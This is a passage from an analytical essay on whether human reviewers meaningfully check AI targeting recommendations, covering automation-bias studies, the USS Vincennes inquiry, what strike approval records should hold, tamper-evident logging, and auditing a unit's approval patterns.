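Armies can object that students working for course credit are not trained crews. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, a much larger sample but still not a military one. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

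People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But these figures count every change of answer, including sensible changes after good advice, so they are a better measure of how easily people are swayed than of how often they make errors. People also changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them less time and also hid part of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

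Later work by Horowitz and Kahn casts doubt on their argument that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently from the general public, whom they had tested. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

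The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice, but the difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. It may be due to military training, as the researchers suggest, or to the kind of person who goes to West Point.

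A targeting cell may well still accept more than 8 per cent of wrong recommendations. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes over the whole survey, and no commander was waiting for their answer. Half of the advice they received was wrong, and an army would be unlikely to buy software with that error rate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, where the aid was right on 88 of 100 events, students followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. The West Point experiment also could not measure omission errors.

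Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots who fly with airline-style computerized displays ("glass cockpits") also make both kinds of error. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, in which participants reversed their judgment of who was a combatant and who was a civilian when an artificial agent randomly disagreed with them.

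The study closest to real targeting suggests the opposite. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a targeting aid in military use. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

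This eases the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but it does not show that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. People who generally distrust a machine reject its correct recommendations along with its mistakes. Participants in an experiment also have no quota to meet and no superior pressing them about a late list. Because results vary this much, an army cannot rely on a published error rate and has to measure its own crews on their own equipment.

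### What the remedies achieve

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested as when it described the adviser as still in testing. The matched public sample hardly reacted to the difference. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the experimenters had made half of the advice wrong under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on a label that was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment. A confidence score could mislead an officer in the same way if the software gives its wrong answers scores as high as its right ones.

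In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations to the recommendations reduced aversion to them and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are trustworthy. Drawing on a review of the research, Kahn and colleagues say that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently, and that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust.

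The nearest evidence on requiring operators to give reasons comes from Mosier and colleagues, who made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. An officer who has to write down a reason for a strike could make the same mistake in good faith, so the system would need to store what was on the screen.

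Delaying the machine's recommendation until reviewers have recorded their own judgment gives them something to compare it with. This could plausibly help, but the aircraft experiments cannot show whether it does, because all participants worked in this order and no group saw the advice first. The delay might also make people cling to their first answer when the machine is right. It also takes time, which the commander with 90 seconds to approve a strike does not have.

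**A second reviewer.** If two reviewers each caught 30 per cent of wrong recommendations independently of each other, together they would catch

1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent.

Skitka tested something similar with 144 students. Half the crews had one person and half had two. Adding the second person, a co-pilot, made no difference to either type of error. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so a second reviewer with no other duties might do better.

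However, two people who see the same recommendation are not independent. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes a study in which flight crews with wrong automated cues followed them more often than crews with a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. Giving the second reviewer the evidence without the machine's conclusion would probably help, though neither experiment tried this.

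In the same experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared three briefings. Students told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions, and those told they must check it followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. Only explaining automation bias and the two errors it causes helped, reducing the average to 2.59, or 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Students given this explanation still missed as many of the events the aid failed to announce as the other students did.

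This is the best-supported remedy of the five, but it does not reduce omission errors. Practice with the system may also do harm if nobody corrects the mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters took it away. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. An army that followed this advice would make its operators pass a test before they used the weapon, which Directive 3000.09 does not require.

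### When the human check makes things worse

Human review can add mistakes as well as remove them. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own wrong judgment. On this account, an automatic system that acted on that identification would not have fired.

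The numbers in the invented example show how easily this can happen. If the reviewer rejected 10 per cent of the right recommendations instead of 2 per cent, the review would throw out 90 valid targets and still approve 70 wrong ones. That makes 160 mistakes, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything. If the reviewer also caught only 5 per cent of the wrong recommendations, the share of wrong targets among those approved would rise to

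95/(95 + 810) ≈ 10.5 per cent.

The two mistakes are seldom equally bad. An officer who wrongly rejects a warehouse as a target can have the staff look at it again the next day, but a ship's crew that wrongly rejects a recommendation to intercept an incoming missile may not get another chance. Rejecting 10 per cent of correct recommendations could therefore be acceptable in a headquarters and disastrous on a ship.

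Some of the evidence for aversion is weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice, and that the public did much the same. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about

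236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 rounds with AI advice.

Since a random half of the advice was wrong, the AI should have contradicted the cadets in only about half of these, or 262, but the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to have counted cadets who kept a correct first answer as rejecting good advice. By the same reasoning, the rates for following wrong advice are too low, because participants whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the wrong answer. Both rates would need recalculating before anyone used them to design a weapon.

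### Designing the test

A convincing test would use the real interface, a realistic workload and operators from the units that will receive the weapon. In some scenes the software would make a wrong recommendation, and in others it would fail to flag a danger. A comparison group would judge the same scenes without the software. This group should not include people who have worked with the software, because they might have learned its errors.

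The testers should also vary the time available for review. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the timing requirements towards the end of a simulated missile-planning mission to see whether people would rely more on the computer. An army could similarly halve the review time midway through an exercise and compare the rejection rates before and after.

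A test needs enough wrong recommendations to estimate how often reviewers reject them. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of them has about a 12 per cent chance (0.7⁶) of approving six in a row, so six are too few to judge one person. If a group of reviewers sees 100 and rejects 30, the true rejection rate probably lies between about 21 and 39 per cent, assuming the reviewers do not all miss the same ones.

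If one recommendation in ten is wrong, as in the example, the testers need 1,000 recommendations to include 100 wrong ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, or an afternoon for ten people. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, the same test needs 10,000 recommendations and 333 hours. Making half of the recommendations wrong would save time, but the reviewers would soon notice and become more suspicious than they would be in service.

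## Judging one strike from its records

Tests before fielding can estimate how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation, but they can't show whether a person made the decision to carry out a particular strike. To determine that, an investigator needs records made at the time to work out what people knew, what they did and what they could have refused before the weapon fired.

One of the most detailed public examples is the inquiry into why the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and ordered his crew to fire two missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments.

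### Reconstructing the strike

An investigator starts with the time line. The Navy hand-delivered the ship's data tapes to its laboratory at Dahlgren under a chain of custody, a written record of everyone who handled them. Analysts extracted a time line from the tapes, and Fogarty's team then fitted the testimony into it. The decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the airliner was first detected. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice. Investigators could also use the time line to rule out some influences on the order. For example, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, but his last report came as the missiles left the launcher, too late to affect the order.

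The clocks used to timestamp the records have to agree. Suppose an officer approves a strike ten seconds before launch, but the clock in the officer's console runs 15 seconds fast. The approval will appear to come five seconds after the launch, as if someone had added it to cover an unapproved attack. Even a correct timeline shows only the order of events. Roberts (1992) warns in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that one event may precede another without causing it.

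Investigators must next establish what each person's screen showed, which may differ from the data the system held. The *Vincennes*'s tapes recorded the airliner climbing, but the ship's large screens, Captain Rogers's main source of visual information, could not display altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on smaller readouts at the consoles, which Rogers usually left to his operators. The officer advising him on air threats had a readout directly in front of him but accepted the reports of a descent without looking at it.

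In this record, people identified the aircraft, contrary to the earlier claim by Kahn and colleagues that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified it as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft.

The investigator also needs the exact wording of any query. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, recounts that Rogers asked about the aircraft by its computer track number, 4474. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but by then the computer had assigned that number to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman, and the airliner's number was now 4131.

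Experts still disagree about what the crew saw. Fogarty's report suggested that stress had led the crew member to distort the data. According to Roberts, a 1992 thesis by Kristen Dotterway argued instead that the crew had correctly read the American jet's descent, but that the track number had been confused. Roberts doubted that anyone would know for certain. Recordings of the individual screens would probably have settled the disagreement.

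The investigator must then list everyone who might have stopped the strike and find out whether each of them really could have. Rogers clearly could. When his adviser asked to engage at 20 miles, he held fire because the ship's electronic sensors had not confirmed the threat. Other people had doubts but no part in the decision. The commander of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture. For a target that software proposed, the list would include the analysts, the legal adviser, the commander and the pilot. The investigator would check the unit's orders to see whether any of them needed a superior's consent to refuse.

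Software versions and settings come next, because a setting can change what a person sees, or whether the weapon needs a person, as on the South Korean sentry robot. On the *Vincennes*, an operator checked the aircraft's identification signal with equipment set to the range of the airport the aircraft had left. The range did not update automatically as the aircraft moved, so the equipment may have picked up a military signal from another plane on the ground.

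If a program learns from data, its records need to identify the version more precisely than "the latest version". *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines (2025)*, a design for automated civilian software releases, would store the original input, the exact model version, including any later training, and the version of the rules used to evaluate the decision. An investigator could then run the recommendation again. If the result differs, either the record is incomplete or the program can produce different outputs from the same input, and the officer should have known which was the case.

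The investigator should hold the main interviews last, when there is other evidence to compare them with. Operators should give their accounts separately, before they see the log. Crowe noted that three other crew members had supported the false report of a descent, but that it was unclear whether they had done so independently. Interviews can also reveal reasons that no log contains. The adviser on the *Vincennes* explained that he had reacted to people he trusted and not to the data.

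Explanations belong in a separate column from observations. According to Roberts, Fogarty suggested stress as an explanation because he could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, and the suggestion became a finding when psychologists testified to Congress. Official statements need the same caution. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet, but it was at 13,500 feet and climbing when the missiles hit it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Fogarty's inquiry contradicted key parts of Crowe's account.

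### What an approval record must hold

An approval record stores what the officer could see, what they did and what they decided, with times. Without it, an investigator has to reconstruct this from people's memories and the wreckage.

| Entry | What to store | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The target, the score and the evidence behind them | Whether the program offered grounds or only a conclusion |
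| Screen | A recording of the officer's display | What the officer could have noticed |
| Material opened | Each file, with opening and closing times, and any refused access | Which evidence the officer could have used |
| Time spent | The time from display to decision, and other tasks in that period | Whether the necessary checks fit |
| Questions | The wording, the answer and who gave it | Whether the officer looked for a mistake |
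| Legal advice | The adviser's name, the facts they had and their advice | Whether the advice concerned this strike |
| Civilian harm | The estimate, its date and its assumptions | Whether anyone could weigh harm against military advantage |
| Software | The version, the settings and the mode of control | Whether the weapon needed an approval |
| Decision | Approval, refusal or change, with the reason, name and authority | Who must answer for it |

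These entries provide evidence about most of the five conditions for a real decision, but no log of a single strike can prove that an officer was free to refuse.

Two proposals for military software would make it easier to record the grounds for a recommendation. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making (2026)*, written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes that each recommendation come with a justification the officer can trace to the data the program consulted. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI (2026)* proposes labeling data with their origin as they enter the system, so that an investigator could see whether two reports that seem to confirm each other come from the same intercepted call.

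The Cove proposes a spoken routine that would work even with old equipment. The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and a warning about doubtful data in a single sentence, and the commander acknowledges each item before authorizing the strike. A voice recorder is enough to preserve the exchange. The recording would show that the commander heard all four items, but not that anyone checked them.

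Civilian designs go further. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations (2026)* describes a log of every query, retrieval, human decision and refused request for access. The most serious actions require a named person's approval and a stored justification. Logging refused requests is useful because it distinguishes an officer who tried to open the drone footage and could not from one who never tried.

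Some weapons already record a good deal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, the *Vincennes* had 21 recording tracks. Analysts could use its tapes to reconstruct radar data, messages from other ships, the operators' actions at their consoles and the automatic rules the crew had switched on. Roberts points out that Aegis also taped radio circuits, but not the crew's internal conversations. The false reports that the airliner was descending travelled over one of the ship's internal circuits, so investigators had to rely largely on memory to establish what people said and when.

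Armed forces also routinely record their attacks with remotely controlled weapons, according to the physicist Altmann in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Much less is public about whether targeting software records which files an officer opened. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's rules for buying software and finds no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the program enters its execution phase, that it makes meaningful human oversight technically possible. As Liang describes it, the Senate bill requires records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets, but does not explicitly require records of what the officer read.

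The army also has to keep the records long enough. *ComplianceAtlas (2026)*, a tool for checking compliance with the European Union's AI Act, tests whether records are kept for the Act's minimum of six months. The Act does not cover military systems, and six months would be too short for them anyway. Dotterway, for example, published her explanation of the track numbers four years after the *Vincennes* fired.

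### Making the record hard to alter

An army that investigates itself could change an embarrassing record, so the system needs a way to reveal changes. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same code.

In a hash chain, each entry also carries the fingerprint of the one before it. If H is the hash function and h₁ the fingerprint of the first entry, then

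h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) and h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂).

Suppose an official edits entry 2, changing the recorded time an officer spent on a target from 21 seconds to six minutes. This changes h₂, which no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 3. But the official can recalculate h₂, h₃ and every later fingerprint within moments. The chain therefore gives little protection against tampering by the army if no one else holds a copy.

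An inspector outside the chain of command who already has h₃, the latest fingerprint, can detect the recalculation because the new chain will not match it. The inspector doesn't need the records themselves.

A signed time stamp shows that a record existed by a given time. An independent service adds the time to the record's fingerprint and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the service stamps the record within a minute of the strike, nobody can have written it after learning who died. A stamp from three weeks later shows only that the record has not changed since then.

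In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) combined these tools in a "glass box", with hardware and software that anyone could examine. They designed it for checks between states, but an army's own inspectors could use it too. One box at the console stores a fingerprint of the engagement record and the time of the command. Another on the weapon records when it fires. Each firing must follow a command, so if the weapon fired 21 times but the console issued only 20 commands, one firing needs an explanation.

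Fingerprints hide the contents of a long video well, but not those of a very short record. If an entry contains only "approved" or "rejected" and a time of day to the second, there are

2 × 86,400 = 172,800

possible entries. An ordinary computer can try them all in about a second and see which one produces the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, provided the army keeps the number secret until an inspector needs it.

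All this proves integrity, meaning that the record hasn't changed since someone sealed it, but not that the first entry was true. If an officer lends a colleague an identity card, the system will preserve the wrong name. If the console displayed old footage with a new date, the system will preserve that error too.

Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. To make forgery harder, they suggest filming the operator's hands on the controls and requiring the operator and commander to use personal physical keys. The film could show that a person pressed the button, but not whether that person considered the strike first or simply pressed the button every time a light came on.

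### Two records of one strike

Suppose a program identifies a building as an ammunition store and recommends striking it, with a score of 0.91. The file on the building contains drone footage, the transcript of an intercepted call and an estimate of civilian harm. The two records below give alternative versions of what the officer did next.

| | 21-second approval | Six-minute approval |
|---|---|---|
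| Recommendation appears | 14:02:10 | 14:02:10 |
| Drone footage | Not opened | Open for 3 minutes |
| Call transcript, 300 words | Not opened | Open for 90 seconds |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Not opened | Open for 40 seconds |
| Questions | None | "When did the drone film this?" Answer after 30 seconds: "At 9.40 this morning." |
| Approval | 14:02:31 | 14:08:10 |

An investigator can use the 21-second record to refute the claim that this officer made a meaningful choice. It shows that the officer saw only an address and a score, neither of which could have exposed a mistake. The investigator first has to rule out other sources of information, since the officer might have studied the building the day before, watched the footage on a wall screen or heard a briefing from an analyst. Evidence of this should be in earlier log entries, voice recordings or the interview. If there is none, the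 officer had no grounds for approval apart from the recommendation.

The short time alone would not be enough, because a fighter pilot who knows the situation can decide faster. A minimum time would not catch this case either. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence, but the officer took four times that long.

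This finding also concerns only one person. If a commander had examined the building that morning and ordered the strike, the officer may have been carrying out the commander's decision, like the pilot with the coordinates. To show that nobody chose the strike, an investigator would need similarly empty records for everyone who could have refused it.

The six-minute record looks much better. The transcript was open for 90 seconds, and reading it at 250 words a minute takes 72. The officer also asked a sensible question, since the footage from 9.40 was more than four hours old. But the officer may have opened the files without looking at them, or might have approved the strike whatever the answer was. The record is therefore consistent with a meaningful choice but doesn't prove that the officer made one.

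To prove it, an investigator would have to know that the officer would have refused if the footage had shown children in the yard, and no record of what happened contains that fact. Two of Fogarty's superiors, reviewing the same evidence, disagreed over a similar question about the *Vincennes*. General George Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal to the decision to fire. Crowe thought that report alone was unlikely to have settled the issue.

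Some invented numbers show how unequal the two records are as evidence. Take 200 approvals, half of them real decisions and half empty. Suppose that one of the 100 real decisions leaves a record like the 21-second one, because the officer knew the building in some way the investigator missed, but 40 of the 100 empty approvals do. An investigator who finds such a record should put the chance of a real decision at

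1/(1 + 40) ≈ 2 per cent.

Suppose also that 80 of the real decisions leave a record like the six-minute one, as do 30 of the empty approvals, because those officers know that the system logs what they open. The chance of a real decision is then

80/(80 + 30) ≈ 73 per cent.

If we start with even odds that someone made a decision, the 21-second record makes the answer nearly certain. With the six-minute record, there is still more than one chance in four that nobody decided anything.

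The investigator has a stronger case that the officer made a decision if an answer the officer received changed what happened. It would have done so if the officer had learned that the footage was four hours old and postponed the strike until a drone had filmed the building again. Whether the building really held ammunition doesn't show whether the officer made a decision, because an officer can approve a lawful target without deciding anything, or examine the evidence carefully and still be wrong.

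### Secrecy, lost links and hindsight

Armies will object that approval records expose informants, sensors and weaknesses in their software. To limit this exposure, a cleared investigator can read the records without publishing them, and an outside body can hold fingerprints of them that reveal nothing useful to an enemy. The army can also delay disclosure. Altmann suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year.

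Partial access to a strike's records limits what an investigator can conclude. In April 2024 an Israeli strike in Gaza killed seven people working for or protecting the aid organization World Central Kitchen, according to DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). The Australian government sent Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin to examine Israel's response. Declassified Australia's *EVIDENCE WITHHELD IN ISRAELI KILLINGS OF AID WORKERS* (2024) pointed out that he watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage without audio. Binskin concluded that the attack had not been knowingly or deliberately directed against the organization. The footage could help him judge what was visible, but any recorded conversation would have been better evidence of what the people involved believed and whether anyone objected. An investigator with partial access should say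 which findings depend on the missing records.

Weapons also lose their data links or destroy themselves on impact. Altmann would have weapons that destroy themselves send their information to the control station just before the attack. Jamming can prevent this, and often does in Ukraine. But when a pilot selects a car and the drone flies the last 500 metres alone, the link still works during the selection, so the console can store an image that establishes which car the pilot chose. The record may lack the final approach, and with it the evidence that the drone hit that car and not a similar one. Wreckage or footage from another drone may show what the weapon hit. If the link had failed before the supposed approval, the operator cannot have sent that approval.

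Officers who know that the system counts opened files will open them, even if they don't read them, and a rule requiring three sources can be met the same way. This makes a full record weaker evidence of a decision. An empty record remains just as damaging, because an officer who wanted to look careful would have had good reason to avoid leaving one. Armies can reduce the problem by not setting targets for clicks or minutes, and by recording things that are harder to fake, such as a specific question or a reason that refers to something in the footage. Seeded tests also help, because an officer who clicks without reading will tend to approve the planted mistakes.

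Hindsight is harder to remove. Once investigators know that a building was full of families, unopened files look like obvious warnings. Crist's comments on the *Vincennes* show one way to deal with this, which is to separate what went wrong from what a person could have known. He wrote that, in hindsight, putting an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence had weakened the checks on what the crew reported, but that Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen this.

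To guard against hindsight, an army can give reviewers only the material that existed at the moment of approval, withhold the result, and mix in records of strikes that went well. The reviewers should judge whether the officer had grounds for a decision, not whether the decision was right. If they still find that the officer had no grounds, hindsight cannot explain their verdict.

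## Judging a unit by the pattern of its approvals

A few hundred records from the same unit give an auditor much better evidence of whether officers would refuse a bad recommendation than a single record, which cannot show this. Some of the recommendations will have been bad, and the auditor can see how often anyone refused. The auditor needs to know roughly how many were bad, but not which ones.

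### How much time the unit has

Take an invented targeting cell in which three reviewers work eight-hour shifts and receive 200 recommendations a day. Together they have 3 × 8 × 60 = 1,440 minutes, so each recommendation gets

1,440/200 = 7.2 minutes.

This assumes that one person reviews each recommendation and that nobody eats, attends a briefing or does other work. If two people must review each one, each person has 3.6 minutes per recommendation.

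A six-minute review like the one in the earlier example would just fit, and the cell could complete at most 240 a day. If the program then starts producing 600 recommendations a day and the army adds no staff, the reviewers must either shorten their checks to 2.4 minutes or leave 360 recommendations waiting. If the cell approves or rejects all 600, an auditor can tell without opening any files that the reviewers shortened their checks. At the 20 seconds reported for some reviews in Gaza, one person could get through 200 in 67 minutes.

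The calculation also treats the eighth hour of a shift like the first. The European Union lets airport baggage screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. The 20-minute limit may not suit reading a file on a building, which is a different task. But an auditor can easily compare rejections in the first and last hours of a shift.

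### Thirty approvals in a row

Suppose that 10 per cent of the recommendations are wrong and that a careful reviewer would catch them all without rejecting any good ones. The chance that this reviewer approves 30 in a row is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4 per cent.

This is the chance that a careful reviewer would produce such a run, not the chance that the reviewer who produced it was careful. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If one bad informant causes ten wrong recommendations on Monday, there may be none to catch for the rest of the week.

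The result depends most on whether the reviewer could have seen the errors. If a family moved into a building last night and nothing in the file shows it, even the most careful reviewer will approve the strike.

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors a careful reviewer could see | Chance of 30 approvals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | All | 4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | Half | 21 per cent |
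| 10 per cent | One in five | 55 per cent |
| 1 per cent | All | 74 per cent |

When only half of the errors are visible, it takes about 62 approvals in a row to bring the chance back down to 4 per cent. That is nearly a full day's work for one reviewer in this cell.

The auditor also has to choose the period before looking at the record. Over 1,000 reviews, even the perfect reviewer in the first row can expect about four runs of 30 or more approvals, so anyone who searches for a long run will probably find one. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who review AI-written code, proposes "streak audits", in which a second person inspects long runs of approvals. A long run is a good reason for that inspection, but it is poor evidence that the reviewer was careless.

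### Why the rejection rate is not enough

A unit that rejects many recommendations may still be bad at spotting the wrong ones. The best evidence comes from judges in an American city who received a program's recommendations when deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. By that measure, they were clearly making their own decisions.

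*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results with what the program would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse by overriding the program, as more of the people they released missed court or were arrested again. The other 10 per cent beat the program, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the program at similar rates and for similar defendants, so an auditor who looked only at override rates could not have told them apart.

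Rejections may also be rarest where they matter most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. An auditor should therefore break down the rejections by score, type of target and source of intelligence, because a cell that rejects 10 per cent of targets overall may never reject one with a score above 0.9.

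Fear of blame can lower the rate too. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that when a program recommended leniency, bail judges made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more often in marginal cases. She thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. An officer who refuses a recommended target can't later cite the program in their defence, as one who approves it can.

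### Comparing reviewers and checking the strikes

If one reviewer rejects 8 per cent of recommendations and another 1 per cent, the first may have received harder cases. An army can rule this out by assigning recommendations at random. Angelova and her colleagues could compare judges because the court assigned cases almost at random.

Random assignment also makes later strike assessments more useful. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 50. The first rejects 40 wrong ones and 10 right ones, and the second rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones. The share of wrong targets among those they approve is

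60/950 ≈ 6.3 per cent for the first and 95/950 = 10 per cent for the second.

The two reviewers have identical rejection rates, but the army can tell from the strike results which one was better if it assesses many strikes. With only 100 assessments for each reviewer, it would expect about six wrong targets for one and ten for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Strike assessments cover only the targets that the unit attacked. If a reviewer rejects a strike on a warehouse, the army may never learn whether it held shells or flour, so it cannot count how many good targets the reviewer rejected. Angelova and her colleagues faced the same problem, since a defendant in jail cannot miss court. Even when the unit hits a building, an aerial assessment may confirm the damage but not who was inside.

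Reviewers who all agree with one another may only be agreeing with the machine. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes. Without the AI's findings, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes as faulty than another did. With the findings on screen, that reviewer marked 59 per cent of scenes, close to the 64 per cent marked by the others. The reviewers accepted 75 per cent of the AI's findings about products, although blind checks suggested that only 46 per cent of such findings were correct. If both figures describe the same set, the reviewers accepted at least 29 wrong findings out of every 100 the AI made about products.

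### What happens when the workload rises

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually detailed record of reviewers under pressure at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI. The volume of code changes grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

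The typical reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. The share of changes on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved silently stayed near 50 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the remaining work. An auditor of a targeting cell could look for the same pattern by comparing the number of recommendations each day with the number of questions reviewers asked. If the recommendations double and the questions don't, the extra targets are probably getting little thought.

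The company's engineers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so perhaps the silent approvals were mostly justified. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects, and a bad software change can stay hidden for a long time, as can a wrongly chosen target.

Experience may reduce scrutiny as well. Yu and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half, and comments on the code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth. Approving more code would have been reasonable if the code had improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to be those who commented less. Approvals of human-written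 code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

In the same study, the median time from the submission of a change to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes were waiting in a queue. If a targeting cell measures review time from the arrival of a recommendation to its approval, a growing backlog will make its reviews look more thorough. An auditor needs to know how long the reviewer had the file open.

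### Planting known mistakes

All these calculations depend on a guess about how many recommendations were wrong. A seeded test avoids the guess because testers place a recommendation they know to be wrong among others in an exercise and see whether the reviewer rejects it. An army that tested its crews before fielding the software can repeat the test with units already using it, whose reviewers may have grown less careful after months of mostly correct recommendations.

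The nearest civilian model is threat image projection, which airports use to test baggage screeners at work. Software inserts the image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. The insertions also make threats appear more often, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that people are more likely to miss threats when they seldom encounter any.

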